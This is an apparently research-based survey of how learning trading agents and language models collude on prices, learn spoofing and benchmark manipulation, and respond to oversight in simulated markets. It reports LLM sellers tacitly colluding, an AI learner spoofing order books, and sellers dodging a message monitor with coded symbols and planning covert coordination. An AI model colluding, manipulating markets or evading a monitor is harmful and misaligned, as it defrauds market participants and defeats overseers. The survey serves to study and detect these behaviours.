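| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A firm gains by upgrading alone but loses most of the extra profit once its rival upgrades too. The 0.7 in the first row is hardly more than random choice would produce. The evidence that learners actively avoid large orders comes mainly from the index rising with more noise or a higher α, reaching 0.8 when both traders used an α of 0.1.

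Dou and colleagues argue that firms might never make the upgrade. They let a second layer of Q-learning choose α, and the traders tended to settle on high values that kept them both profitable. A human developer could still notice the opportunity and make the upgrade.

### Who pays

Both kinds of restraint make prices less accurate. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of random ones. With ξ at 500, a full cartel would trade a quarter less than competing traders, which lowers this ratio by 44%. The price would move only half of the way from the asset's average value to its true value, compared with two-thirds under competition. The learners' restraint also reduced liquidity, meaning that a random order left the market maker with a larger unwanted position.

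In the low-noise market, each learner earned about 54 per period, nearly all of it from the investors who ignored news. With a noise standard deviation of 100, the learners earned the same amount, but only 88 of their combined 108 came from these investors and the other 20 from random traders. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases. Most of the investors' and random traders' losses would have occurred under competition too, because informed traders make money from uninformed ones even when they don't restrain their trading.

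### Should anyone call this collusion?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a column distributed by Bloomberg, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues say their traders had no agreement, communication or intent, so Brown questions how they could have colluded.

Dou and colleagues use a behavioural definition of collusion, under which traders collude if they earn more than in the competitive outcome while each could gain in the short term by deviating, at the others' expense. They accept that learning bias may not count as collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition, but consider it equally important because it harms the market in much the same way. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with two of the researchers, Dou says they had expected price triggers under low noise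 and were surprised that profits stayed high in very noisy markets.

For the low-noise traders, the disagreement is mostly about words. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" for restraint without an agreement, and these traders did punish deviations. Brown's complaint is stronger against the high-noise result, where a trader forgoes profit because its estimates are wrong, and its rival would do nothing if it took that profit. This learning bias is not tacit collusion under the definition that requires enforcement. The behavioural definition includes it only because that definition doesn't depend on how anyone would respond to a deviation.

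In conference slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang accepts the word "collusion" but asks whether real traders would train for so long, whether they would have enough data, and what would happen when market conditions changed. Training time is a serious problem. At one trade per second, around the clock, 20 million periods take almost eight months and 50 billion take nearly 1,600 years. Firms would have to train in a simulator, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. A trader trained that way would still have to cope with unfamiliar rivals, and in the pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues, collusion largely collapsed when sellers first met opponents they had not trained with.

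Yang also questions whether the algorithms have learned the principles their behaviour resembles. The answer matters less for enforcement than for predicting how an algorithm will trade in a market that is new to it.

### Market makers that learn to quote

The learners discussed so far trade on information. A market maker, by contrast, risks trading with someone who knows more than it does. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) explains that the bid-ask spread in the standard Glosten–Milgrom model compensates the market maker for this risk.

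A wide spread is not in itself a sign of collusion. Suppose an event contract has an even chance of paying a dollar, and one trader in five knows the outcome while the rest buy or sell at random. Out of 100 traders, 60 will want to buy if the answer is Yes and 40 if it is No. A buyer is therefore right 60% of the time, so a dealer has to charge 60 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay a seller only 40 cents. Even with competition, the spread is 20 cents.

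Undercutting is also hard to learn in such a market. If two dealers both ask 66 cents and split the buyers, each earns an average of 3 cents per buyer who arrives. A dealer that asked 65 would get every buyer and earn 5 cents on average. But each sale either earns 65 cents or loses 35, depending on the event. With α at 0.01, these random results leave the table entry for 65 cents off by about 3.5 cents in a typical period. That error is larger than the 2-cent gain from undercutting, so a Q-learner can easily rank the lower price as worse.

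Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, put Q-learning market makers into a Glosten–Milgrom market. The market makers coped with better-informed customers but charged more than the competitive price, and the markup shrank as more of them joined. Yang summarises the result as a failure to undercut, and cites it as further evidence that Q-learners tend to make safe choices. Dou and colleagues point out that these market makers have no memory. They can't base today's quote on what a rival did yesterday, so retaliation can't explain their wide spreads.

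Xiong and Cont studied a dealer market, where dealers compete for customers' orders through their quotes. Their dealers learned with neural networks instead of tables and shared no information except through market prices, yet spreads could still settle above the competitive level. Wide spreads can therefore arise without table-based learning, but they don't by themselves show whether a dealer would have responded to a narrower quote.

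Lillo and Macrì looked at a different kind of restraint, between two traders selling the same asset. Suppose each has 1,000 shares to sell over two periods, starting from a price of $100, and every 1,000 shares sold permanently lowers the price by $1. If both sell 500 shares in each period, each receives $1,500 less than it would have at $100 a share. If one instead sells 750 in the first period, its shortfall drops to about $1,438, but the other's rises to $1,625. If both try to get ahead, each sells about 667 shares in the first period and has a shortfall of about $1,556.

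Lillo and Macrì gave a more complex version of this problem to two Q-learners that used neural networks. The learners' schedules were much closer to the cooperative solution than to the competitive one. As with the dealers, this shows that the traders held back, but not whether they would have punished each other for rushing. Testing that would require forcing one trader to sell early.

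## Can an agent that only seeks profit learn to spoof?

In simulations, trading agents rewarded only for profit have learned spoofing-like behaviour, and they did so more easily than others learned to collude. A single agent can learn to spoof on its own because it only needs other traders to rely on the order book, whereas collusion requires rivals to hold back too. It is harder to judge how likely this is in a real market, because the researchers chose the available actions, the reward and how everyone else behaved.

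### Why misleading orders pay

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated market with two kinds of trader. One kind sets its prices from its own noisy information about what the asset is worth, so a pile of false orders cannot mislead it. The other kind also studies recent orders to work out which prices other traders will accept. For each bid it might make, it estimates the chance of success as

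successes / (successes + failures).

Successes are recent bids at or below that price that led to a trade, plus all offers to sell at or below that price. Failures are bids at or above that price that nobody took. The trader then chooses the price with the highest expected gain.

Suppose such a trader thinks a Yes share in the rain contract is worth 50 cents. At 37 cents it counts 6 successes and 2 failures, so it estimates a 75% chance of success and an expected gain of 0.75 × 13 = 9.75 cents. At 39 cents it counts 7 successes and 1 failure, for an expected gain of 0.875 × 11 = 9.6 cents, so it bids 37. Now a spoofer adds 100 bids at 37 cents, and nobody takes them. The trader's estimated chance of success at 37 drops to 6/108, or less than 6%, and its expected gain to 0.7 cents. Its estimate for 39 cents stays the same, because only bids of 39 or more count as failures there. The trader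 now bids 39, and the price begins to rise.

Wang and colleagues wrote their spoofer by hand. It kept a bid for 200 units just below the best bid and moved it whenever the best bid changed. It could react instantly, so nobody filled the order. Prices rose in every environment that contained book readers, and more so in the thinner market. With 28 traders, the book readers together lost 184 on average, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19. For comparison, the total possible gains from trade in that market were about 18,400.

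Spoofing added little to the spoofer's own profit. Wang and colleagues tested a version that bought one unit, spoofed for a while and then sold. It earned 206.1 on average, about 2% more than the 201.8 earned by a trader that did the same without spoofing. Most of the profit came from buying low and waiting for the price to recover. With 65 traders, the figures were 50.5 and 46.3, a difference of about 9%.

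When Wang and colleagues let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer of them read the order book, but in most environments some still did, because the information was useful even with false orders mixed in. Book readers also made prices more accurate and raised the total gains from trade, so a market without them would be safe from this kind of spoofing but would usually lose these benefits.

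### A learner that found the pattern

Byrd tested whether a learner would discover the trick for itself. The simulated stock market had 500 traders who bid at random around their private valuations, 500 who traded when the price strayed from their valuations, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price movements from the order book. Byrd first confirmed that a hand-written spoofer could make money there, mostly at the expense of the ten fast traders, and then replaced it with a Q-learner that had six possible actions:

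- buy a set quantity at the market price;
- place a bid slightly below the current price;
- sell all its shares;
- cancel all its open orders;
- cancel its open orders and place a new bid near the current price;
- do nothing.

The learner received only a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether selling now would meet its profit target, and whether the market had moved since it placed its last bid. Its reward was the gain or loss each time it sold its shares, minus a small fee for every message it sent to the exchange.

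Placing a misleading bid earns nothing at first and costs a fee. The learner can still come to value it, without any notion of misleading anyone, because Q-learning passes the value of a later reward back to the actions that led to it. Suppose that selling after a price rise earns $100, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and the price usually rises one step after the bid goes in. The Q-table entry for placing the bid then climbs towards $90, less the fee. If the price rarely rises without the bid, the entry for doing nothing stays lower.

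To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network on 2.6 million sequences of twenty orders and cancellations, about 3% of which came from the hand-written spoofer. The network gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1, using only whether each item is an order or a cancellation and whether it is on the buy or sell side. On sequences not used in training, it produced 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing.

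Byrd defines spoofing as a high score from this detector, which measures how closely a trader's actions resemble those of one hand-written program. A high score does not establish that the trader misled anyone or intended to, and US law requires that intent.

Each learner trained for ten simulated market days and then traded for ten more, and Byrd repeated this ten times. The final comparison gave these averages:

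| Learner | Profit per day | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Could only buy, sell or do nothing | $405 | 0.000 |
| Had all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Had all six, with the detector adjusting its choices | $21,871 | 0.043 |
| Had all six, with the detector reducing its reward | $19,987 | 0.072 |

In the second row, the unconstrained learner's profit is for bids of 2,500 shares, while its score is an average over six bid sizes. Its profit ranged from $23,644 with bids of 750 shares to $120,997 with bids of 1,500, and at four of the six sizes it earned more than the hand-written spoofer. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects happened when other traders accidentally filled its misleading bids.

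The other traders' losses are better evidence than the score. When the learner's bids were for 2,500 shares, the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day. Less than 1% of that went to the learner, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who did not rely on the order book. When the learner could only buy, sell or do nothing, nine of the fast traders lost less than $1,800 each, and the fastest made money. This difference is hard to explain unless the learner's bids distorted the fast traders' predictions.

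The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the learner's profit came from spoofing. The restricted learner could neither cancel orders nor place resting bids, so some of the gap between $405 and $61,764 may reflect ordinary patient buying. The fast traders also never changed their method, however much they lost. Real firms losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day would stop or adapt, as some of the book readers did in Wang and colleagues' market.

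Fixed opponents also help explain why ten days of training were enough. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, whose rivals were also learning, needed hundreds of thousands of periods.

### Training a learner not to spoof

Byrd used the detector to guide the learner in two ways. The simpler method multiplies the profit from a successful sale by 1 minus the detector's score. If the score is 0.9, a $1,000 profit counts as only $100, so training reinforces the actions that led to it less strongly.

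The other method changes how the learner chooses actions. The program adds each possible action to the learner's recent history, runs the detector on the result to get a score, and multiplies the action's Q-table entry by 1 minus that score. It then picks an action at random, with each action's probability proportional to e raised to its adjusted entry. Suppose the entries are 4 for placing a bid and 2 for doing nothing. Without the adjustment, the learner would choose the bid 88% of the time. If the score is 0.8 with the bid and zero with doing nothing, the bid's entry falls to 0.8 and the learner chooses it only 23% of the time.

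Both methods kept about a third of the unconstrained learner's profit and brought the score close to zero. Byrd concludes that a learner can stay profitable without spoofing. But the guided learners still earned about fifty times as much as the restricted one, and nine of the ten fast traders still lost roughly $85,000 each per day. Some of the guided learners' bids may therefore still have misled these traders, in ways unlike the original spoofer's. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises, and a learner trained this way may end up doing what the detector misses.

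### When is spoofing the most profitable strategy?

Byrd studied one learner in one market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas looked for conditions under which any algorithm that finds the best strategy will manipulate the order book. The latest version of their model is in García Arenas (2025), *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*.

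The model starts from a regularity in Nasdaq data. Call the order book buy-heavy if more than twice as many shares rest at the best bid as at the best selling price, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. In April 2023, a one-share order for Amazon stock at the best price had these chances of filling within one second:

| Order book | Order to sell | Order to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Sell-heavy | 10.1% | 17.7% |
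| Neutral | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Buy-heavy | 19.0% | 10.4% |

Traders who see many bids expect the price to rise and hurry to buy. A market maker with shares to sell therefore benefits when the order book has more bids than offers, and it can create that imbalance by placing a large bid.

At each step, the market maker in the model can place a small or a large limit order on either side, send a market order for one unit, or do nothing. Unfilled limit orders disappear before the next step. A large order usually tilts the order book for the next step, and other traders fill at most one unit of it. The market maker earns half the spread whenever one of its limit orders trades, and incurs a penalty proportional to the square of the number of units it holds.

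García Arenas counts a sequence of actions as manipulation if a market maker with units to sell places a large bid, the order book becomes buy-heavy, and the market maker then offers to sell. None of these actions is manipulative on its own. The same definition applies, with buying and selling swapped, to a market maker that has sold more than it owns and needs to buy.

The Amazon figures show why such a sequence can be the best choice. Suppose the market maker holds two shares and the order book is sell-heavy. If it leaves the order book alone, its tilt will change as it usually does, and an offer to sell in the next second will have a 12.5% chance of filling. If a large bid makes the order book buy-heavy, the chance is 19.0%. Assuming that the large bid always works, three plans for the next two seconds compare as follows:

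| Plan | Expected trades | Expected change in shares held |
|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell, then offer to sell | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| Small bid, then offer to sell | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| Large bid, then offer to sell | 0.37 | −0.01 |

Each trade earns about 0.6 cents. A market maker that badly wants to reduce its holding will take the first plan, while one that doesn't mind holding shares will earn most from the third. In the model, a large bid is no more likely to trade than a small one, so the tilt is the only reason to prefer the large bid.

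García Arenas proves that two things can rule manipulation out:

- **A strong dislike of inventory.** The large bid might trade and leave the market maker with even more to sell. If the penalty for holding units is high enough, this risk outweighs the better chance of selling afterwards. A more tolerant market maker manipulates in more situations.
- **A very narrow spread.** The market maker earns half the spread on each trade, so when the spread is close to zero there is little to gain from filling orders faster, and a market order is a cheap and certain way to sell. A wider spread makes manipulation worthwhile for a larger range of penalties.

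Tolerance also affects whether the market maker wants its large bid to trade. In García Arenas's calculations for Amazon and Cisco, a very tolerant market maker was better off if somebody filled the bid, because it could then quickly resell the extra share at a profit. A somewhat less tolerant one was better off if nobody did. The thesis uses "spoofing" only for the second case, whereas Cartea and colleagues' 2023 version used it for both. The narrower use is closer to the US legal definition.

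### The test on Nasdaq data

García Arenas tested whether real markets meet the conditions, using order-book data for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla at time steps of 5 seconds, 1 second and half a second. The main condition is that buy orders fill more readily than sell orders when the order book is sell-heavy, and less readily when it is buy-heavy. This held for all 18 combinations of stock and time step. A further technical condition, that the two sides of the market are roughly symmetrical, failed only for Microsoft at half a second. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that fails one of them could still reward manipulation.

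The large order also has to tilt the order book often enough. For some stocks, about half the time was enough. For Cisco and Intel, whose order books rarely swing from one side to the other on their own, the order had to tilt the book 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the length of the step.

In this test, García Arenas estimated how small hypothetical orders would have fared on Nasdaq, without having an algorithm trade there, and assumed that a large false order would influence other traders as much as a real imbalance does. The model also holds the chances of an order being filled constant, although traders might come to distrust the order book if manipulation became common.

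The proof also assumes that the algorithm learns the best available strategy. The Q-learners that Dou and colleagues studied in noisy markets did not, because a run of bad luck could make them permanently stop placing a profitable order. The Nasdaq results are therefore evidence that these markets would reward manipulation, but only indirect evidence that a particular program would learn it.

### Two market makers in the same order book

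García Arenas also put two market makers into the model, one with a tenth of the other's penalty for holding inventory. Large orders on opposite sides cancel each other out, but a large bid from either market maker gives both a buy-heavy order book to sell into. Each started with the strategy that would be best if it were the only market maker. In a second version, both then kept learning together by Q-learning until their strategies stopped changing.

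In one Amazon case, with half-second steps, both market makers started with four units to sell. Without further learning, the less tolerant one carried out about 16 manipulative sequences in 50 steps and the more tolerant one about 18. After they learned together, the counts fell to 1 and 15. García Arenas interprets this as coordination, in which one market maker tilts the order book and the other takes advantage of it.

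This looks more like free-riding than tacit collusion. The less tolerant market maker benefits from a tilted order book without the risk of placing large bids, and the study did not test whether either market maker would retaliate if the other changed its behaviour.

García Arenas also reports that two market makers starting with no inventory can manipulate more together than separately. That comparison is doubtful because the figures for market makers trading alone include two different averages, 14.5 and 17.4, for the same market maker starting with the same four units of Amazon stock. Some of these figures seem to be in the wrong columns. If they are rearranged to be consistent, joint learning from zero inventory made the less tolerant market maker manipulate less and left the other almost unchanged.

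### Did the agents discover manipulation, or did researchers build it in?

In *Learning unfair trading* (2016), Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang gave their learner ready-made honest and manipulative actions, including spoofing. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo explain in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) that the learner only had to work out when those actions were worth using, given the trading costs, the penalties and the state of the market. Such a study can help a regulator choose a penalty, but it can't show that a learner would invent spoofing, because the designers had already supplied it.

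Byrd's learner had to put the sequence together from separate actions, so its result is stronger evidence that an agent can learn to spoof. But Byrd had first checked that those actions could be combined into profitable spoofing, and one of them, replacing old bids with new ones near the current price, is a step that spoofers use. The model of Cartea and colleagues similarly gives its agent large orders that always disappear before the next step. A learner with hundreds of possible order sizes and prices would have many more combinations to search.

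Other experiments have studied manipulation through real trades instead of cancelled orders. Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-performing strategies, in an artificial market with traders who follow price trends. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the algorithm produced a pump-and-dump strategy of buying to start a price rise and then selling to the trend followers.

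Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied a trader with outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from the market's own transactions. Their deep reinforcement-learning trader gave up profit in the market to move the benchmark, and gained more on its outside holdings than it gave up. Its reward included those holdings, so it learned the manipulation without being told to. A rule against misleading cancellations would not catch this, because the trades are genuine.

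Tsaknaki and colleagues asked whether a learner could profit from a round trip, in which it starts and ends with no holdings. Their market uses a formula, rather than an order book, to determine how trades move the price. The effect of a trade grows much more slowly than its size, so twenty purchases of one unit each raise the price by 20 steps, while a single sale of 20 units lowers it by only about 1.3. A trader can therefore profit by pushing the price up with many small purchases and selling everything at once near the top, provided that the direct cost of trading doesn't use up the gain.

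After 500 practice episodes, a learner based on neural networks settled on this pattern, buying for twenty steps and selling in the last. In 1,000 test runs at each of three levels of volatility, it made a small but statistically significant profit when volatility was low or moderate. At moderate volatility, it also earned more than a method that was given the correct form of the price formula but had to estimate the formula's parameters from data. That method lost money on average when it had data from 500 past orders, and made a fifth of the learner's profit when it had 5,000.

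This is a weaker case of discovery than it seems, because the formula that Tsaknaki and colleagues used rewards buying at every step instead of matching the learner's actual cash flow. The rules of the exercise force the learner to sell everything at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign in the formula, the learner sold first instead. The reward thus pushed it towards trading in one direction, which is most of what the manipulation requires.

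At the highest volatility level, the learner's average profit was indistinguishable from zero. The average profit of a strategy calculated with full knowledge of the market was also indistinguishable from zero, although more test runs might have revealed a small gain. Tsaknaki and colleagues set this level to match Microsoft stock in April 2018. The learner reliably made money at only two levels, both less than a fifth as volatile.

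## Do language models collude when they are prompted but not trained to trade?

Language models with no special training in pricing often settle on prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, whereas Q-learners need hundreds of thousands. It is much less clear that a threat of retaliation keeps those prices up, because most of the experiments measured prices and profits without forcing any seller to undercut. In some experiments the sellers could message each other, so any coordination could be explicit, while in the others they saw only prices and any coordination had to be tacit.

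### GPT-4 in the pricing game

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the pricing game of Calvano and colleagues. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each copy received its production cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and up to 100 rounds of history, covering both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It also received two short files it had written the round before, one of plans and one of insights. The prompt left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a program.

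The researchers compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the model to explore different strategies, and neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation. The profit prompt also ruled out actions "which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt suggested risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

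Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 under both wordings. With the undercutting wording, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the sellers made about 55% of the extra profit available to a cartel. With the profit wording, prices were significantly higher, sometimes above the cartel price of 1.92, and profits were close to a cartel's. When the researchers asked whether undercutting usually sells more, GPT-4 answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either wording, so new information does not explain the effect of the remark about lower prices.

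A third prompt kept the undercutting wording and added that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. An impatient seller should be quicker to undercut, yet the average price hardly changed, at 1.685. This is a weak test of patience because the prompt did not specify how much the seller should discount future profit.

### Did fear of a price war keep prices high?

Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences mentioning price wars among more than 88,000 in GPT-4's plans, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether these sentences affected prices, they rewound the runs to points in rounds 2 to 13, replaced the plans with a single warning about price wars, emptied the insights file and let the model choose again. The average price rose by 0.039. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Both versions erased the old notes, so the difference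 must come from the inserted sentences.

The notes therefore influence prices, at least early in a run, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and cartel prices.

The researchers also looked for retaliation in ordinary price movements. With the profit wording, when a seller priced 10 cents below its usual level, its rival's price tended to be about 1 cent lower in the next round, and the effect then faded. With the undercutting wording, the rival's price was only about a fifth of a cent lower. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

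Such a mild response would probably not deter a seller from cutting its price. By the stronger of these figures, if one seller permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70, its rival would eventually lower its price to about 1.78. Under the game's demand formula, the first seller would then earn about 6% more than before. An average over everyday price movements could still hide a harsher response to a large cut. A test that forces a price cut, like the one Tran and Yu built for language-model agents, can detect such a response.

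### What newer models did

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit wording. The average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. The sellers made about 43% of the extra profit a cartel would make, which is less than GPT-4 made with the same wording but well above the competitive level.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in a similar game, with two prompts much like those of Fish and colleagues. Their average collusion indices for six of the models were:

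| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

A negative index means the sellers earned less than they would have under competition. Llama's prices stayed below cost in the three-seller game. The weakest models therefore priced too low to make money and did not collude.

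The two-seller figures are probably too high. Lee and Park give the competitive profit as 0.183 per potential customer, but the demand formula gives 0.223, and one of Sonnet's averages was 1.04, which is more than a perfect cartel could earn. If they used their stated benchmarks throughout, the correct index would be about 0.79 for Sonnet and 0.30 for GPT-5, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The three-seller benchmarks look right, but each average comes from only six runs, and Sonnet's results varied widely between them.

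A high price can also be a mistake. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two copies of GPT-5-mini settled at 2.31, far above the cartel price, when told to value future profit. At that price each seller earns about 0.239 per potential customer, hardly more than under competition. When told to care only about current profit, the same model charged 1.05, barely above cost, although the competitive price was 1.47. It seems to have followed the tone of its instructions more than the profit figures. A price of 2.31 still hurts customers, even though the sellers gain almost nothing.

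### Auctions and divided markets

Fish and colleagues also had two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the full value, leaving no profit. That almost happened when the prompt stressed that higher bids are more likely to win. When the prompt stressed that lower bids save money, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value. This is less than a quarter of the 50% each would make under perfect collusion, where both bid almost nothing and each wins half the time.

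Competitors can also avoid competing by splitting up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha, Cai and Chen had language-model firms choose how much to sell of several goods. The firms divided the markets between them, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

Firms can earn more by dividing markets between them than by competing in each one. Suppose two firms can each sell two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is $12 minus the total number of units of it sold. If they compete in both, each firm sells 4 units of each good at $4 and earns $32. If each takes one good for itself, it sells 6 units at $6 and earns $36. Either could then make another $9 by selling 3 units of the other's good, so something must still deter them from doing so. Specialisation is not always collusive, because a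 firm that can supply one good more cheaply would concentrate on it under competition too.

### When sellers can message each other

The trading format closest to an exchange is the double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post offers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five language-model sellers and five language-model buyers traded for 30 rounds. A unit cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, and each trader could trade one unit per round. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest offers and set each trade's price halfway between the two. Sellers could normally also send one message per round to all the other sellers, so they could coordinate explicitly.

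The researchers used GPT-4.1 throughout and varied the conditions as follows. The number of trades, out of a possible 150, is a rough estimate from the profits and prices.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
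| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Messaging clearly changed how the sellers reasoned. A separate model scored their written plans for signs of coordination, without seeing the messages, and the scores were higher when messaging was available. The sellers also asked for higher prices. But the prices at which they traded rose by less than $3, with overlapping confidence intervals, and their total profit did not rise. Many buyers refused to pay the higher prices, so the sellers made fewer trades at slightly better prices.

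Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, everyone could trade at any price from $80 to $100, so a price of $91 may reflect tougher bargaining rather than collusion. Without messages, the sellers' offers fell below $90 after the first ten rounds, so this experiment shows little sign of tacit collusion in an exchange-like market.

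The overseer had a clearer effect, lowering average prices by about $4. The sellers' prompt included a warning that a new system was monitoring their messages and that colluders would lose their licence. The overseer, another language model, scored the messages and limited all later ones to five characters if it gave its worst score. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow for lower prices. One planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

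Pressure from the chief executive outweighed this effect. In a message, the chief executive told sellers that the company was tracking the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission those that did not keep healthy margins. Prices rose to about $96 with or without the overseer. This doesn't prove that the sellers colluded more, because the message may have given each of them its own reason to hold out for a high price, a possibility that Agrawal and colleagues also raise.

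### Optimising the prompt instead of training the model

A prompt that a developer optimises for profit can do some of the work of training. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, automated the process with GPT-5.2:

1. Two sellers start with a basic prompt and no extra advice.
2. They compete in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each, seeing each other's prices but exchanging no messages.
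3. Another language model reads each seller's history and notes and rewrites the advice to raise profits. It may include only general strategies and no specific prices, so that the advice can't serve as a secret agreement on a number.
4. Both sellers receive the same new advice, and the cycle repeats, three times in all.

The sellers already charged more than the competitive price before any optimisation. Afterwards their prices were steadier and they split the profit more evenly, with each seller's profit closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03 after the third cycle). The evidence for these changes is one modest statistical result, and the sellers' total profit did not change significantly. The sellers also priced steadily above the competitive level in four new markets with different demand, so the advice was not tied to the markets it came from.

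The advice is ordinary text, so a developer can read it. After the second cycle, the advice was to "ratchet" prices upwards when competitors' prices drifted up, keeping a stable gap. If both sellers do this, their prices can climb together. After the third cycle, the advice was to price somewhat below the market leader, avoid ties and not test higher prices for too long. Parts of this are ordinary competitive advice, and two sellers can't both be the cheaper one. Tian did not test what would happen if one seller undercut the other by more than the advice allows.

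The set-up also favoured coordination. Tian describes the optimiser's goal as aggregate profit, and both sellers received identical advice. Independent firms would each optimise for their own profit, and one firm's optimiser might find a prompt that earns more by undercutting the other firm. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, when one seller had the profit wording and the other had the undercutting wording, prices stayed above the competitive level but the undercutting seller earned more. A developer who compared the two prompts in that market would keep the undercutting wording.

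### More sellers and different sellers

Keppo and colleagues used versions of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that anyone can download, to study differences between sellers. The sellers again saw only prices. In most experiments, the researchers used a version with 32 billion parameters and told it to discount future profit by 5% per round. Each result below is an average of ten runs.

| Pair of sellers | Final price |
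|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 |
| One patient model, one told to value only current profit | 1.62 |
| One model unable to see the other's past prices | 1.58 |
| One 32-billion-parameter model, one with 14 billion | 1.78 |
| One model and a Q-learner that had stopped learning | 1.51 |
| One model and a Q-learner that was still learning | 1.58 |

Two models that valued only current profit ended at 1.47, so this model, unlike GPT-5-mini, could find the competitive price.

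Differences in goals and information weakened coordination, but a difference in size did not. The larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one experimented and eventually followed. This took 458 rounds on average, compared with 195 for two models of equal size. Both models came from the same developer and shared much of their training, so the result is weak evidence about models from rival companies.

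Agrawal and colleagues did mix rival companies' models. The average trade price was $91.44 when all five sellers were GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 with three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers. The mixed group's total profit was the highest. All these differences are within the margin of error, and the sellers could exchange messages, so neither study shows that variety among language models protects buyers. Whether different models make the same forecasting errors is a separate question, which affects prices in event markets even if nobody coordinates.

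Coordination was weakest between a language model and a Q-learner. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learners can't interpret the language model's cooperative pricing. A simpler explanation is that the Q-learners had too little time to adapt. They had trained against other Q-learners, and the experiment stopped after 1,000 rounds, far fewer than Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed to start colluding with an unfamiliar rival.

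Adding sellers had a larger effect. Three DeepSeek models settled at 2.00, the full cartel price for a market of that size. Four settled at 1.63, and five never settled, with the lowest price averaging 1.51 in the last round. Keppo and colleagues describe 1.51 as only 3% above the competitive level, but they compare it with the competitive price for two sellers. For five sellers, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31, so even the lowest price was about 15% above that.

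### Can a reader detect collusion from what the models write?

A language model usually writes out some reasoning before it acts, and a regulator or exchange could in principle read it. Lee and Park checked this reasoning against behaviour in two ways. They compared the influences a model described, such as a rival's price affecting its own, with statistical links in the data. They also used keywords to classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and compared this with whether the seller priced below, above or at its rival's last price.

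Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest prices, openly wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. The divergence between its stated intentions and its pricing was 0.10, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 a complete mismatch. Its account of what influenced what matched the data poorly, scoring 0.68 out of 1. GPT-5 had the best score on that measure, 0.94, and still charged more than the competitive price. Across the nine models, scores on that measure had no significant relationship with collusion.

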